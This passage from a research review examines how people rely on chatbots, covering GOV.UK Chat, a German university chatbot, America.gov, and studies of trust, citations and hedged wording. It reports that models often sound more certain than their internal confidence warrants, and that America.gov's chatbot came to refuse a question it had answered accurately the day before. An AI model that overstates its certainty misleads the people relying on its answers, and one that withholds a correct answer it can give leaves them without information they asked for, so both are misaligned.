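So the SUV buyers relied too much on a wrong answer, while many of the people with medical problems failed to use a right one. This is probably because the car tool gave a single answer, while the medical models left the user to choose among several. Official chatbots give both kinds of answer. "You have seven days to claim" is easy to follow even when it is wrong. A passenger who reads that they may be entitled to a refund, a voucher or nothing, depending on the fare, can still pick the wrong option.

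The medical results also affect how we should read the accuracy figures that organizations publish. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, as judged by experts and automated tools. That score measures the answers to the questions people typed, not whether they typed the right question or what they concluded from the answer. The team has since enabled the chatbot to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, which should help people ask the right question.

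Testing a chatbot on simulated users would not have revealed these losses. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a model playing the patient, that model named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its successes did not predict which cases real people would find hard. Newer models may be better at drawing out missing details, but finding out would take another test with real people.

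### When people have both

Both experiments tested the chatbot separately from the other sources. In everyday life, people can ask a chatbot and then look the answer up, but that may not prevent overreliance.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, May 2026) tested this by giving 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a general-purpose chatbot based on GPT-4.1, with working links. Half of the answers were wrong. A button next to the chatbot opened a page of Google results, and participants could also use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

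The chatbot still had a large influence on participants' answers. Their odds of answering correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended far more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 opened them for none, and only about a quarter checked some answers but not others. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong, as we would expect if wrong answers look just like right ones. As a result, much of the checking was of answers that were already correct.

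Trust helped on right answers and hurt on wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues measured it with a questionnaire about chatbots in general. When the chatbot was right, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.7 times as high for a participant whose trust was one standard deviation above average as for an average participant. When the chatbot was wrong, they were about 30% lower. The two effects cancelled out over the whole experiment, so more trusting people were neither better nor worse off overall. With a chatbot that is right nine times in ten instead of half the time, trusting it would usually pay. (The questionnaire came after the task, so the experience may have affected the answers.)

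Surprisingly, people who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate. Yazan and colleagues think participants fixed on the chatbot's answer because they saw it first, then accepted a single matching source as confirmation. That is plausible, but the design of the questions may also explain the result. The researchers took the wrong answers from the most common misleading search results, so a participant who checked a wrong answer on Google had a good chance of finding a page that supported it.

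An organization's own rules should be a better check. If the chatbot says that a passenger has 30 days to claim and the airline's page says seven, the page shows that the chatbot is wrong, as long as it is the right page. The study therefore probably underestimates how much checking would help with official chatbots. It may also overestimate how many people check, because participants had a search button in front of them and knew that an extension was recording their visits. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned about the extension, so those who remained may not be typical.

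Participants who consulted other AI tools answered more accurately, but a given participant did no better on the questions where they used those tools more. The difference in accuracy may therefore reflect the kind of person who consults other tools. Half of the participants used a warm version of the chatbot, with emojis and friendly remarks, and they agreed with its wrong answers more often than the others did.

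### How often people open the source

Every GOV.UK Chat answer links to the original guidance. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) adds that the chatbot tells users when to check that guidance, and that people in research sessions valued the links. The links only work as a check if people open them, and the available figures for link use are low.

The US survey *Laypeople’s Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines* found that most people still turned first to a search engine for health questions. Google often puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its results, so people can now use a search engine without reading a web page. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked on a source cited in the summary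 in about 1% of visits to pages that had a summary.

People were also less likely to click on a search result when the page had a summary (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one) and more likely to end their browsing session (26% compared with 16%). Summaries appear more often for some kinds of search, such as long questions, but the differences remained when Chapekis and colleagues accounted for this and for each person's habits. The data are observational, so they cannot prove that the summaries caused the differences. The 1% may also be slightly too low, since it covers only the first three sources in each summary.

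People seem to open few of a chatbot's links even when their task is to judge its answers. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine general-purpose chatbots, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a click rate of about 12% and a hover rate of about 22%. Hovering can bring up a preview of the source. Twelve students are too few for a reliable estimate, but Yazan and colleagues found a similar result. Most of their participants visited other websites, but the chatbot's links made up only 1% of the non-AI pages they opened. Counting clicks on a chatbot's links can therefore miss people who check somewhere else.

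A low click rate doesn't necessarily mean that people rely too much on the chatbot. Someone who wants to know when an office opens has little reason to read further if the answer looks sensible. It would be more worrying if people opened the source just as rarely when they were about to sign a lease or could miss a deadline, but none of these studies separated important questions from trivial ones.

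There is no comparable figure for GOV.UK Chat. Government Digital Service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes a feature labeled "check this answer", which links to the pages the chatbot used. In testing, users followed the links when they wanted more detail or reassurance. They also took the official pages as a sign of credibility, and a link can have that effect even if nobody opens it. In the later pilots, more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions, and users said they appreciated being able to check answers at the source. The published findings don't include how many users checked.

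### Would people have understood the rules anyway?

One objection is that few people read official rules carefully, and that before chatbots they skimmed a page, asked a friend or guessed. If so, it is unfair to compare chatbot users with people who find the right page and understand all of it.

Some of the evidence supports the objection. Even when Google showed no AI summary, people clicked on a result in only 15% of their visits to search pages. In the medical study, most people who used their ordinary resources chose the wrong course of action, although many of them had consulted the NHS website.

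The BIT experiment is evidence against this objection. Of the people who had only the government page, 90% found the information easy to understand, and they scored slightly higher than the groups with a bot. The SUV searchers also did very well. The objection is therefore strong for rules that are scattered or hard to apply, but weak for facts that people can look up on one clear page.

It is more useful to compare how often the chatbot is right with how often its users would be right without it. Someone who follows a chatbot without checking will be right as often as it is. In the car experiment, people using search chose correctly about 93% of the time, so people who never checked the tool would have done as well only if it was right at least that often. The accuracy needed was far lower in the medical study. A participant who gave the model the full description and copied its recommendation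 would have been right about 56% of the time, more often than people in any of the four groups.

Average accuracy doesn't capture all of the risk, though. A chatbot can mislead everyone who asks the same question, whereas people misread a page in different ways. Most of the SUV buyers who asked once and got a wrong answer had pasted in the question word for word. But an organization that discovers such an error can correct it for everyone at once, which it can't do when readers misunderstand a page. A correct page also doesn't help someone who stops at the chatbot's answer. Blanchard and colleagues note that when Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

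To judge official chatbots, we need to know how often people get the rules right by themselves, but that figure is mostly missing. GOV.UK Chat's 90% might be much better than what people achieve by searching GOV.UK, or it might be worse. When readers of Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) asked how the chatbot compared with searching or browsing the site, the lead data scientist replied that the team had not compared them directly because its existing measures were unsuitable.

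## Does an organization's name or logo make people trust a chatbot more?

When a passenger asks an airline's chatbot about a refund, the airline's name above the answer could make it look more reliable, even though the underlying model may be one that anybody can use. There is some evidence of this. Users of a German university's chatbot said they trusted it more than ChatGPT, although both ran on the same model by default. Some early users of GOV.UK Chat thought its answers couldn't be wrong because they came from GOV.UK.

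The name itself may not have been the cause. Official cues don't always make people more willing to follow a chatbot. In one experiment, an official voice made Indian health workers much less likely to accept wrong advice.

None of the studies in this section isolated the effect of a name. That would require giving people the same working chatbot with and without the name, and recording whether they acted on its answers. BIT put all the bots in its experiment on government pages, so it had no unbranded version for comparison. Liu and Sinchaisri compared a city's AI with a personal assistant, but both were simulated.

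### How a name could affect trust

The usual explanation is trust transfer, in which people's trust in an organization carries over to its chatbot. A passenger who has flown with an airline for years knows the airline but not its chatbot, so they judge the chatbot by the airline. This can be sensible, because the airline wrote the refund rules and has a reputation to lose. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which customers' trust in a company's service chatbot depended partly on their trust in the company.

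If people's trust in an organization carries over to its chatbot, seeing the organization's name should raise trust in the chatbot mostly among people who already trust the organization. The name could also raise trust in other ways, such as by making a new tool seem familiar, which might affect everyone equally. Researchers can therefore look for trust transfer by checking whether the name's effect grows with trust in the organization.

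Hannig and colleagues place this within a broader theory, the Trustworthiness Assessment Model. It assumes that users cannot directly observe how trustworthy a system is, so they judge it by cues. A cue can be anything they notice about the system, such as a logo, the wording of an answer or a page about how the system works. Their judgment will be accurate only if relevant cues are available and they notice and interpret them correctly.

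Users may be judging how well the system performs, how it handles their data, and what its owner wants from them. A university's logo is decent evidence about the owner's motives, since a university has less reason than a company to make money from its students' questions. The logo may also be some evidence about data protection, but it is poor evidence about performance, because the university may have licensed the same model as other organizations. The risk is that someone who rightly trusts the university's motives will also assume that its chatbot is accurate.

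A logo also appears with both right and wrong answers, so at best it can indicate how accurate the chatbot is on average, not which answers people should reject. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, the "AI nurse" scored no better than ChatGPT, so a label that suggests expertise does not always increase trust.

### A university's chatbot compared with ChatGPT

The German university introduced its chatbot in late 2024. By default, the chatbot sent users' messages to OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud, with a standing instruction to be a helpful assistant. Users could switch to a few other models. The university did not train its own model. Its main contribution was the interface, which had its own name, logo and colors and showed how much of the monthly allowance remained.

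This chatbot was official because the university offered it, but unlike GOV.UK Chat, it had no special access to the institution's rules. People mostly used it to write or improve text, and about half also used it to look for information. The study is therefore better evidence about trust in a branded tool than about trust in official answers.

Between March and May 2025, Hannig and colleagues surveyed 526 students and employees. Of these, 116 used both the university's chatbot and ChatGPT at least once a month, and they answered the same questions about each on scales from 1 to 5. ChatGPT also ran on GPT-4o at the time. The survey measured attitudes and self-reported behavior.

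| Average rating (1–5) | University chatbot | ChatGPT | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 | 0.73 |
| Hallucinations noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 | −0.72 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 | −1.15 |
| Caution about hallucinations | 4.18 | 4.13 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Usefulness | 4.01 | 3.98 | 0.04 (not significant) |

The effect size here is the average difference between the two ratings, divided by how much that difference varied from person to person. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so the gap in trust was fairly large. Since people found the two chatbots equally useful, the gap didn't just reflect general enthusiasm for the university's product.

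Hannig, Bush and colleagues (2025) published their predictions in *Campus AI vs Commercial AI* before the survey. They expected users to take the logo as a sign that the university had approved the chatbot, and therefore to be less critical of it.

Participants rated statements about hallucinations, such as whether they had noticed the chatbot making up facts. These ratings are hard to interpret because they depend on both how often the chatbot made things up and how often participants caught it. If the two chatbots were equally accurate, lower ratings for the university chatbot would suggest that participants caught fewer of its mistakes.

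To check this, Hannig and colleagues tested the university's chatbot and ChatGPT on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. On 50 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the university's chatbot gave 25 false answers and ChatGPT gave 19. On 10,000 examples from HaluEval, which measures how well a model recognizes made-up answers, the university's chatbot was right 71.9% of the time and ChatGPT 70.1%.

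Hannig and colleagues conclude that the university's chatbot may hallucinate more often while users notice it less. The claim that it hallucinates more often is doubtful, because a difference of six questions in 50 could easily be chance and a test of popular misconceptions doesn't represent what students normally ask. Still, the benchmarks give no reason to think the university's chatbot was more accurate, so it is interesting that users noticed fewer hallucinations from it.

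Participants said they were careful with both chatbots, for example by checking important information elsewhere, and their reported caution did not differ significantly between the two. Hannig and colleagues suggest that the familiar interface may have made people less alert to errors without changing their deliberate habits. Another possible explanation is that the three questions on caution did not measure any one thing well, since the answers barely correlated with one another.

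### Why the logo may not be the cause

The two chatbots differed in more than their branding. The university kept chats out of model training, processed data within the EU and limited access to its own network. Users therefore had good reasons to worry less about privacy, and privacy concerns showed the largest difference. Better privacy may also have raised the trust scores, because the trust questions covered good intentions and integrity as well as ability. Someone could trust the university's chatbot more without thinking its answers were more accurate.

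ChatGPT displayed a notice under the text box that it could make mistakes, while the university's chatbot gave its warning only on the login page. This difference alone could have made people notice more errors in ChatGPT, whatever logo they saw. ChatGPT also had web search and file uploads, which the university's version lacked.

The 116 participants had chosen to use the university's chatbot even though they also used ChatGPT, and the researchers recruited some of them through the university chatbot's landing page. People who had tried it and disliked it were therefore probably less likely to be in the group. All the participants also rated the university's chatbot first, which could have influenced the comparison.

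The most serious problem is that the trust result did not hold among people who regularly used only one of the two systems. Hannig and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between 70 users of the university's chatbot and 217 users of ChatGPT, although the differences in privacy concerns and noticed hallucinations remained. Perhaps people think about the provider mainly when someone asks them to compare two chatbots. The groups may also have differed in other ways, or been too small to show a modest effect.

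Some other explanations look less likely. Although 41% of the 116 participants had at some point switched the university's chatbot to another model, the results were the same among the 68 who said they never had. Participants used ChatGPT more often, which gave them more chances to see it fail, but the difference in noticed hallucinations remained after accounting for how often they used each chatbot. The difference also didn't depend on how much people knew about the university's system.

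The study is good evidence that people who know both chatbots see the university's as more trustworthy. It is only suggestive evidence about the logo's effect, because the university's chatbot also had privacy protections and a less visible warning.

### What happened with GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is more relevant here because people ask it about official rules. The British government also has one of the strongest brands of any organization that runs a chatbot. More than 11 million people visit GOV.UK each week, and the Government Digital Service cites polling in which the site was the country's most widely recognized digital service.

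In the first pilot, in 2023, the team tested the chatbot with a dozen people and then invited 1,000 more to try it. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than the current one. Of the 157 people who answered a survey, nearly 70% found the responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But the answers were not accurate enough for a government site, and a few contained hallucinations.

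The Government Digital Service also reported that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of error because they found the GOV.UK brand credible and associated it with a duty of care. This is the most direct evidence that a government's name can produce misplaced trust, since the team saw it among people using a real official chatbot. But the team didn't publish how many users thought this way and had no unbranded version to compare it with, and it is unclear whether anyone acted on a wrong answer.

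In later research in 2024, the team showed people different designs, some of them deliberately provocative, and found that users took the crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy. Some users believed that an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly. Others thought that answers from GOV.UK could not be inaccurate, or that they could spot any errors themselves.

The belief that information from GOV.UK must be right is partly reasonable, because the chatbot draws on official guidance, which is usually right. But these users overlooked that the model writes a new answer from that guidance and can leave out a condition or choose the wrong page, so they treated its summary as though the government had published it.

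The team responded by making the chatbot look less like the rest of GOV.UK. It added an avatar, an emoji and the label "experimental", and explained the risk of errors in a series of messages before users started. Afterwards, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot could give inaccurate information, a much higher share than before. But the team had also changed how it asked the question, so the improvement is uncertain.

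Two more pilots followed, first on the web, where 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and then in the GOV.UK app, where 641 people asked 2,670. The chatbot's accuracy score rose from 76% to 90% because of the team's work and newer models. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that one answer in ten was false.

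According to the Government Digital Service, the chatbot also scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. If so, people are probably right to trust it more than ChatGPT on benefits or visas. The university's chatbot, by contrast, ran on the same model as its rival and had no special source of information. An official chatbot can be more accurate, but users can't tell from the name whether it is.

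User satisfaction hardly changed over this period. In the app pilot, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, about the same as in 2023. The app figures come from only 45 survey responses and a different group of users, so they can't rule out a change. Still, they are a reason not to treat satisfaction as a measure of accuracy, because people can usually tell whether an answer was clear and quick but may not know whether it was right.

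The government added the chatbot to the GOV.UK app without publicity on March 26, 2026, and officially launched it on May 14. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions by then. The app had 563,000 registered users that month, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026), so about 1.4% of them had used the chatbot. That share is weak evidence about trust, because most users had probably not heard of the chatbot.

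Government Digital Service says the chatbot's performance in the pilot continued after the soft launch. In the pilot, it answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If it answered the same share of those 15,000 questions, and 10% of the answers fell short, it would have given about 1,300 flawed answers under the government's name.

### Three answers about tax

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested the GOV.UK chatbot in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes one good answer, one wrong answer and one that was right only under certain conditions.

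The good answer was to someone with £5,000 of bank interest who asked whether they had to file a tax return. The chatbot correctly said this was below the £10,000 threshold for savings income, and added that other circumstances could still require a return.

In the wrong answer, the chatbot said that a person giving a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax. The tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due even though the owner received no money. Someone who relied on the answer could face a large, unexpected bill.

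In the third case, a person with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to give back their winter fuel payment. The chatbot answered "No", but the rule depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000. A pensioner with another £3,000 from savings or rent would be over it. The chatbot then suggested checking total income and linked to the correct guidance, but a user who stopped at the first line would have missed this.

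All three answers carried the same official name. A user who trusted the chatbot because of that name would have got a good answer about the savings but a bad one about the house. They would have needed to know some tax law or read the guidance to tell which was which.

LITRG thought the chatbot's accuracy on its tax questions was below 90%, but its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. It also tested the chatbot's answers, not how people responded to them. Its examples show what can go wrong when people trust an official chatbot too much, but not how often people do.

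### Does trust in the organization carry over?

The German study tested this directly, and the result doesn't fit trust transfer well. Each additional point of trust in the university went with 0.34 points more trust in its chatbot, but also with 0.27 points more trust in ChatGPT. The difference between the two was not significant.

For a person with average trust in the university, the statistical model predicts that the university's chatbot will score 0.53 points above ChatGPT. For a person who trusts the university one point more, the predicted gap is 0.59, which is barely larger. Hannig and colleagues suggest that some people are more trusting in general, whether of universities or of software. But the study had 116 participants instead of the planned 250, so it could have missed a small effect.

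An Estonian study also found no link between people's trust in government and their willingness to use a government chatbot. Alishani and Homburg (2025), in *When citizens meet the chatbot*, gave 1,058 people descriptions of imaginary encounters with a government chatbot and asked whether they would use one. The descriptions varied in how much information the chatbot required and how well it explained its decisions. People were more willing to use a chatbot if they thought it would be useful and if they trusted technology.

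Estonia is a useful place to study this question because its citizens are used to dealing with the state online and find a government chatbot less strange than people elsewhere do. But this may also make Estonia unusual, since people whose digital services already work well may care more about whether a new one is useful than about who runs it.

All the imaginary chatbots in the study belonged to the government, so it couldn't show whether people would have been less willing to use a private one. It also measured only intentions, and no one received an answer they could follow or reject. Someone might use a government chatbot because it is the quickest option, without much trust in the chatbot or the government.

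Evidence from China suggests the opposite. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in early 2025 who had recently used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product. They rated ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek. Neither is an official chatbot, and the survey measured only attitudes, but these included trust in the government and its AI policies.

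Huang and colleagues distinguished two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is the belief that a system is competent and reliable, while affective trust is closer to feeling that it understands and supports you. DeepSeek scored slightly higher on cognitive trust (3.58 out of 5 against 3.50) and led by a wider margin on affective trust (3.44 against 3.18).

| Trust in the AI (1–5) | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | Gap |
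|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, low trust in government | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive, high trust in government | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Affective, low trust in government | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Affective, high trust in government | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

"Low" and "high" here mean one standard deviation below and above the average. Among people with low trust in government, the two models scored about the same. Among those with high trust, DeepSeek scored clearly higher, especially on affective trust. Trust transfer predicts this pattern, which the German study didn't find.

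However, the models were also different. DeepSeek may have suited Chinese users better, and many could reach ChatGPT only by getting around restrictions. Those differences could explain why people preferred DeepSeek overall, but they explain less well why the preference was stronger among people who trusted the government. Such people may also be more patriotic or more wary of foreign products, which could account for their stronger preference.

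The studies may disagree partly because they measured trust differently. The Chinese survey measured trust in the government's handling of AI, which is close to trust in a domestic AI. The German survey measured a more general belief that the university would look after people's interests. A student can believe that and still doubt that the university knows much about language models.

Huang and colleagues also cite research in which trust in government reduced Chinese citizens' aversion to chatbots in public services. Trust transfer probably happens in some settings, but it isn't automatic. At least in the Chinese survey, it also seems to affect how people feel about a chatbot more than how competent they think it is, and competence matters more to a passenger asking about a refund.

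### An official voice that made people more careful

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) is the only study in this section that asked people whether they would follow specific right and wrong answers. It found the opposite of the earlier worry that official cues make people follow wrong answers. The study was carried out in August 2024 with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. These women advise families on matters such as vaccination and childbirth, and none had used a chatbot built on a language model before.

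The researchers made mock-ups of four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same medical content in different styles. One was neutral, one described what most health workers in the area did, and one told stories about a named colleague. The fourth had the health department's emblem as its picture and began its answers with phrases such as "As per Health Department guidelines".

The workers first compared the chatbots in pairs and chose the ones they preferred. They then read four exchanges and said whether they would follow the advice, which was correct in some and deliberately wrong in others. Two exchanges were about routine questions with clear answers, and two were about harder situations, such as a family that refuses to let a mother give birth in a clinic.

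| Chatbot's voice | Preferred | Followed wrong advice, routine | Followed wrong advice, harder | Followed right advice, routine | Followed right advice, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 36% | 55.6% | 53.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| What most colleagues do | 59% | 57.1% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 71.4% |
| Stories about a colleague | 87% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 93.8% |
| Health department | 18% | 9.1% | 7.1% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

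The health department's voice was the least popular but produced by far the least overreliance, and the workers still followed about nine in ten of its correct answers. The friendly colleague was the most popular, and the workers followed nearly all of its advice, right or wrong.

In interviews, some workers said the formal style made them stop and think. One said, "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared". Others said the department's chatbot was like a government circular, or that it felt as if it was checking up on them. The colleague's stories felt like a conversation with someone who understood the job, and some workers took them as evidence of what could be done locally.

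The differences are large but based on few cases. The percentages for the health department's wrong advice represent 1 case out of 11 and 1 out of 14, and those for the colleague's wrong advice represent 18 out of 20 and 16 out of 16. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact percentages would probably change a lot in a larger study.

Another possible explanation is that the official errors were easier to recognize. A wrong answer in the department's voice misstated the department's own guidelines, which the workers had studied in training. They had no way to check a wrong answer in the colleague's voice, because it was a claim about what somebody had done.

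This limits how far the findings apply to the public. A health worker can check an official-sounding answer against years of training, but an airline passenger usually doesn't know the refund rules. A formal tone might make the passenger pause too, but they would have nothing to check the answer against. The mock-ups also changed the emblem, the name and the wording together, so the study can't show the effect of a logo alone. The effects might also differ in real conversations, especially once people get used to the official style.

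Even so, the study is a good reason not to assume that people will follow whatever looks official. It also shows that the chatbot people like best may be the one most likely to mislead them. If the health department had chosen the design that workers said they preferred, it would have picked the colleague.

### Who controls the answers

An official mark is useful for identifying who controls a chatbot, but it doesn't guarantee accurate answers. America.gov's answer to a question about widespread fraud in the 2020 election changed within a day of the site's launch. On September 29, 2026, it replied that federal assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome. According to The Straits Times, the reply to the same question the next day was "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections". The federal record and the website's name had not changed.

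At first, the chatbot had also contradicted President Trump on climate change and term limits, according to *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026). The article's headline attributes the change to the White House, but The Straits Times found it unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site. On the second day, after the change, the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under President Biden was the worst ever.

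Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, shared one of the first-day answers with the comment "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". His political joke depends on the idea that an official chatbot's answers represent the views of the people who run it. That idea was misleading here, because the answer contradicted the president. Trust transfer can cause underreliance as well as overreliance, since someone who dismissed the chatbot because they distrusted the administration would have rejected a correct answer.

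These reports describe a chatbot refusing to answer, rather than giving false answers, and they don't cover how users reacted. But answers to more ordinary questions could change in the same way. An airline could change what its chatbot tells people about refunds overnight, and the page would look the same. A passenger who had acted on the earlier answer might have trouble showing what it was, which is one reason to follow LITRG's advice and take a screenshot.

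## How do confident wording, explanations and citations change reliance?

When a passenger asks how long they have to claim a refund, an airline's chatbot could reply only "seven days", or it could add "I'm not sure", explain the deadline, or link to the page with the rule. The answer is the same each time, but people may be more willing to follow it in some forms than in others.

Hedged wording makes people less confident in an answer, which helps only if the chatbot hedges mainly when it is wrong. Explanations make people more likely to follow an answer, whether it is right or wrong. Links to good sources help some people reject wrong answers, but links to bad sources can also raise trust. None of the experiments in this section tested an official chatbot, and several measured attitudes rather than behavior.

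### How sure the model is and how sure it sounds

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words, which researchers can use to measure how confident it is in an answer. On a multiple-choice question, a model might give option C a probability of 46%. The reader sees only a fluent paragraph about why C is correct, and may end up 95% sure of it.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this gap with 301 people in the United States. Some participants read multiple-choice exam questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, an older Google model. Others read trivia questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. All participants estimated the probability that each answer was right.

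The researchers measured calibration error and discrimination. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident people are and how often the answers are right. If people are 90% sure of a group of answers and 60% of those are right, the error for that group is 0.30. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

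| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers, default wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Discrimination (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers, default wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
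| Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With the default wording, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities distinguished the two fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. The overestimate would probably be smaller for a more accurate chatbot.

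In a second experiment, the models wrote answers at three different lengths, beginning with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For all three models, people were more confident in an answer when its wording was more confident. They were also more confident in longer answers, even though the extra length didn't help them tell right from wrong.

To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched confidence of 65% or lower, and "sure" matched confidence above 75%. Calibration error and discrimination both improved for all three models, as the table shows. This was a simulation, and the researchers chose the cutoffs that gave the best results. But when they averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, GPT-3.5's readers still did better than with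 the default wording (0.203 for calibration error and 0.649 for discrimination).

Matched wording did not help people answer the questions themselves. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People could tell which answers were doubtful but didn't know the right ones. An airline passenger, by contrast, can check a doubtful answer by reading the rules or calling the airline.

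### Why matching the wording is difficult

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound surer than they are. First, developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. Second, once a model has given an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

A model asked how sure it is may still overstate its certainty. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes a model that wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it used words and in 80% when it gave a numerical rating. Yet people seem to prefer numbers. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight US chatbot users, most of whom preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence".

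The interviewees also disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so they wouldn't need to.

Even honest wording may not help people spot wrong answers. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it said "I am 90% sure" after every answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that current models are much better at estimating their average error rate than at identifying which answers are wrong. If so, a chatbot that hedges often enough to cover most of its errors will also hedge on many right answers.

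### What people do with a hedge

Two early studies of uncertain wording appeared in 2024. *Relying on the Unreliable*, by Zhou and colleagues, used a trivia task to study when people accept an answer and when they look it up. Steyvers and colleagues note that this task did not use real model outputs. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* tested medical answers from an AI search engine. The phrase in its title reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective, according to Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*.

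Later results are less encouraging. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment in which 4,927 people representative of US adults read Google AI summaries on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Some summaries had the AI's low-confidence text highlighted in orange, and others also had its high-confidence text highlighted in green. Both versions lowered trust, and the orange-only version lowered it more.

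People who saw the highlighting also clicked less and spent less time on the results. They seem to have discounted the information without checking it, which would mean relying too little on correct answers. But Li and Aral measured trust and willingness to share, so we don't know which answers people would have acted on.

Villavicencio and colleagues measured behavior by giving 192 people in the US eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw no information about uncertainty. Others saw uncertainty shown as a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Everyone could open links or search Google before deciding.

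| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading individual words increased overall agreement with the chatbot, with no clear sign of a larger increase for right answers than for wrong ones. The step-by-step diagram didn't change agreement, but it reduced checking. People who saw it clicked links for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no display, and they searched the web less. One participant said they hadn't checked because the tool seemed to summarize all the key information.

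These displays used the model's own estimates, which are often too confident. The red highlighting in the car-shopping experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues worked better, probably because it marked the one measurement that mattered, which people could ask for again.

Warren and colleagues tested confidence labels and sources with 5,151 US adults, each of whom judged one example of a chatbot conversation. The labels and sources had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, but these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. People using an official chatbot often have to act before they know whether its answer is right.

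A hedge can reduce reliance on wrong answers, but it may well reduce reliance on right answers too unless the chatbot can distinguish between them. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but made people reject more right answers.

### Why explanations persuade people of both right and wrong answers

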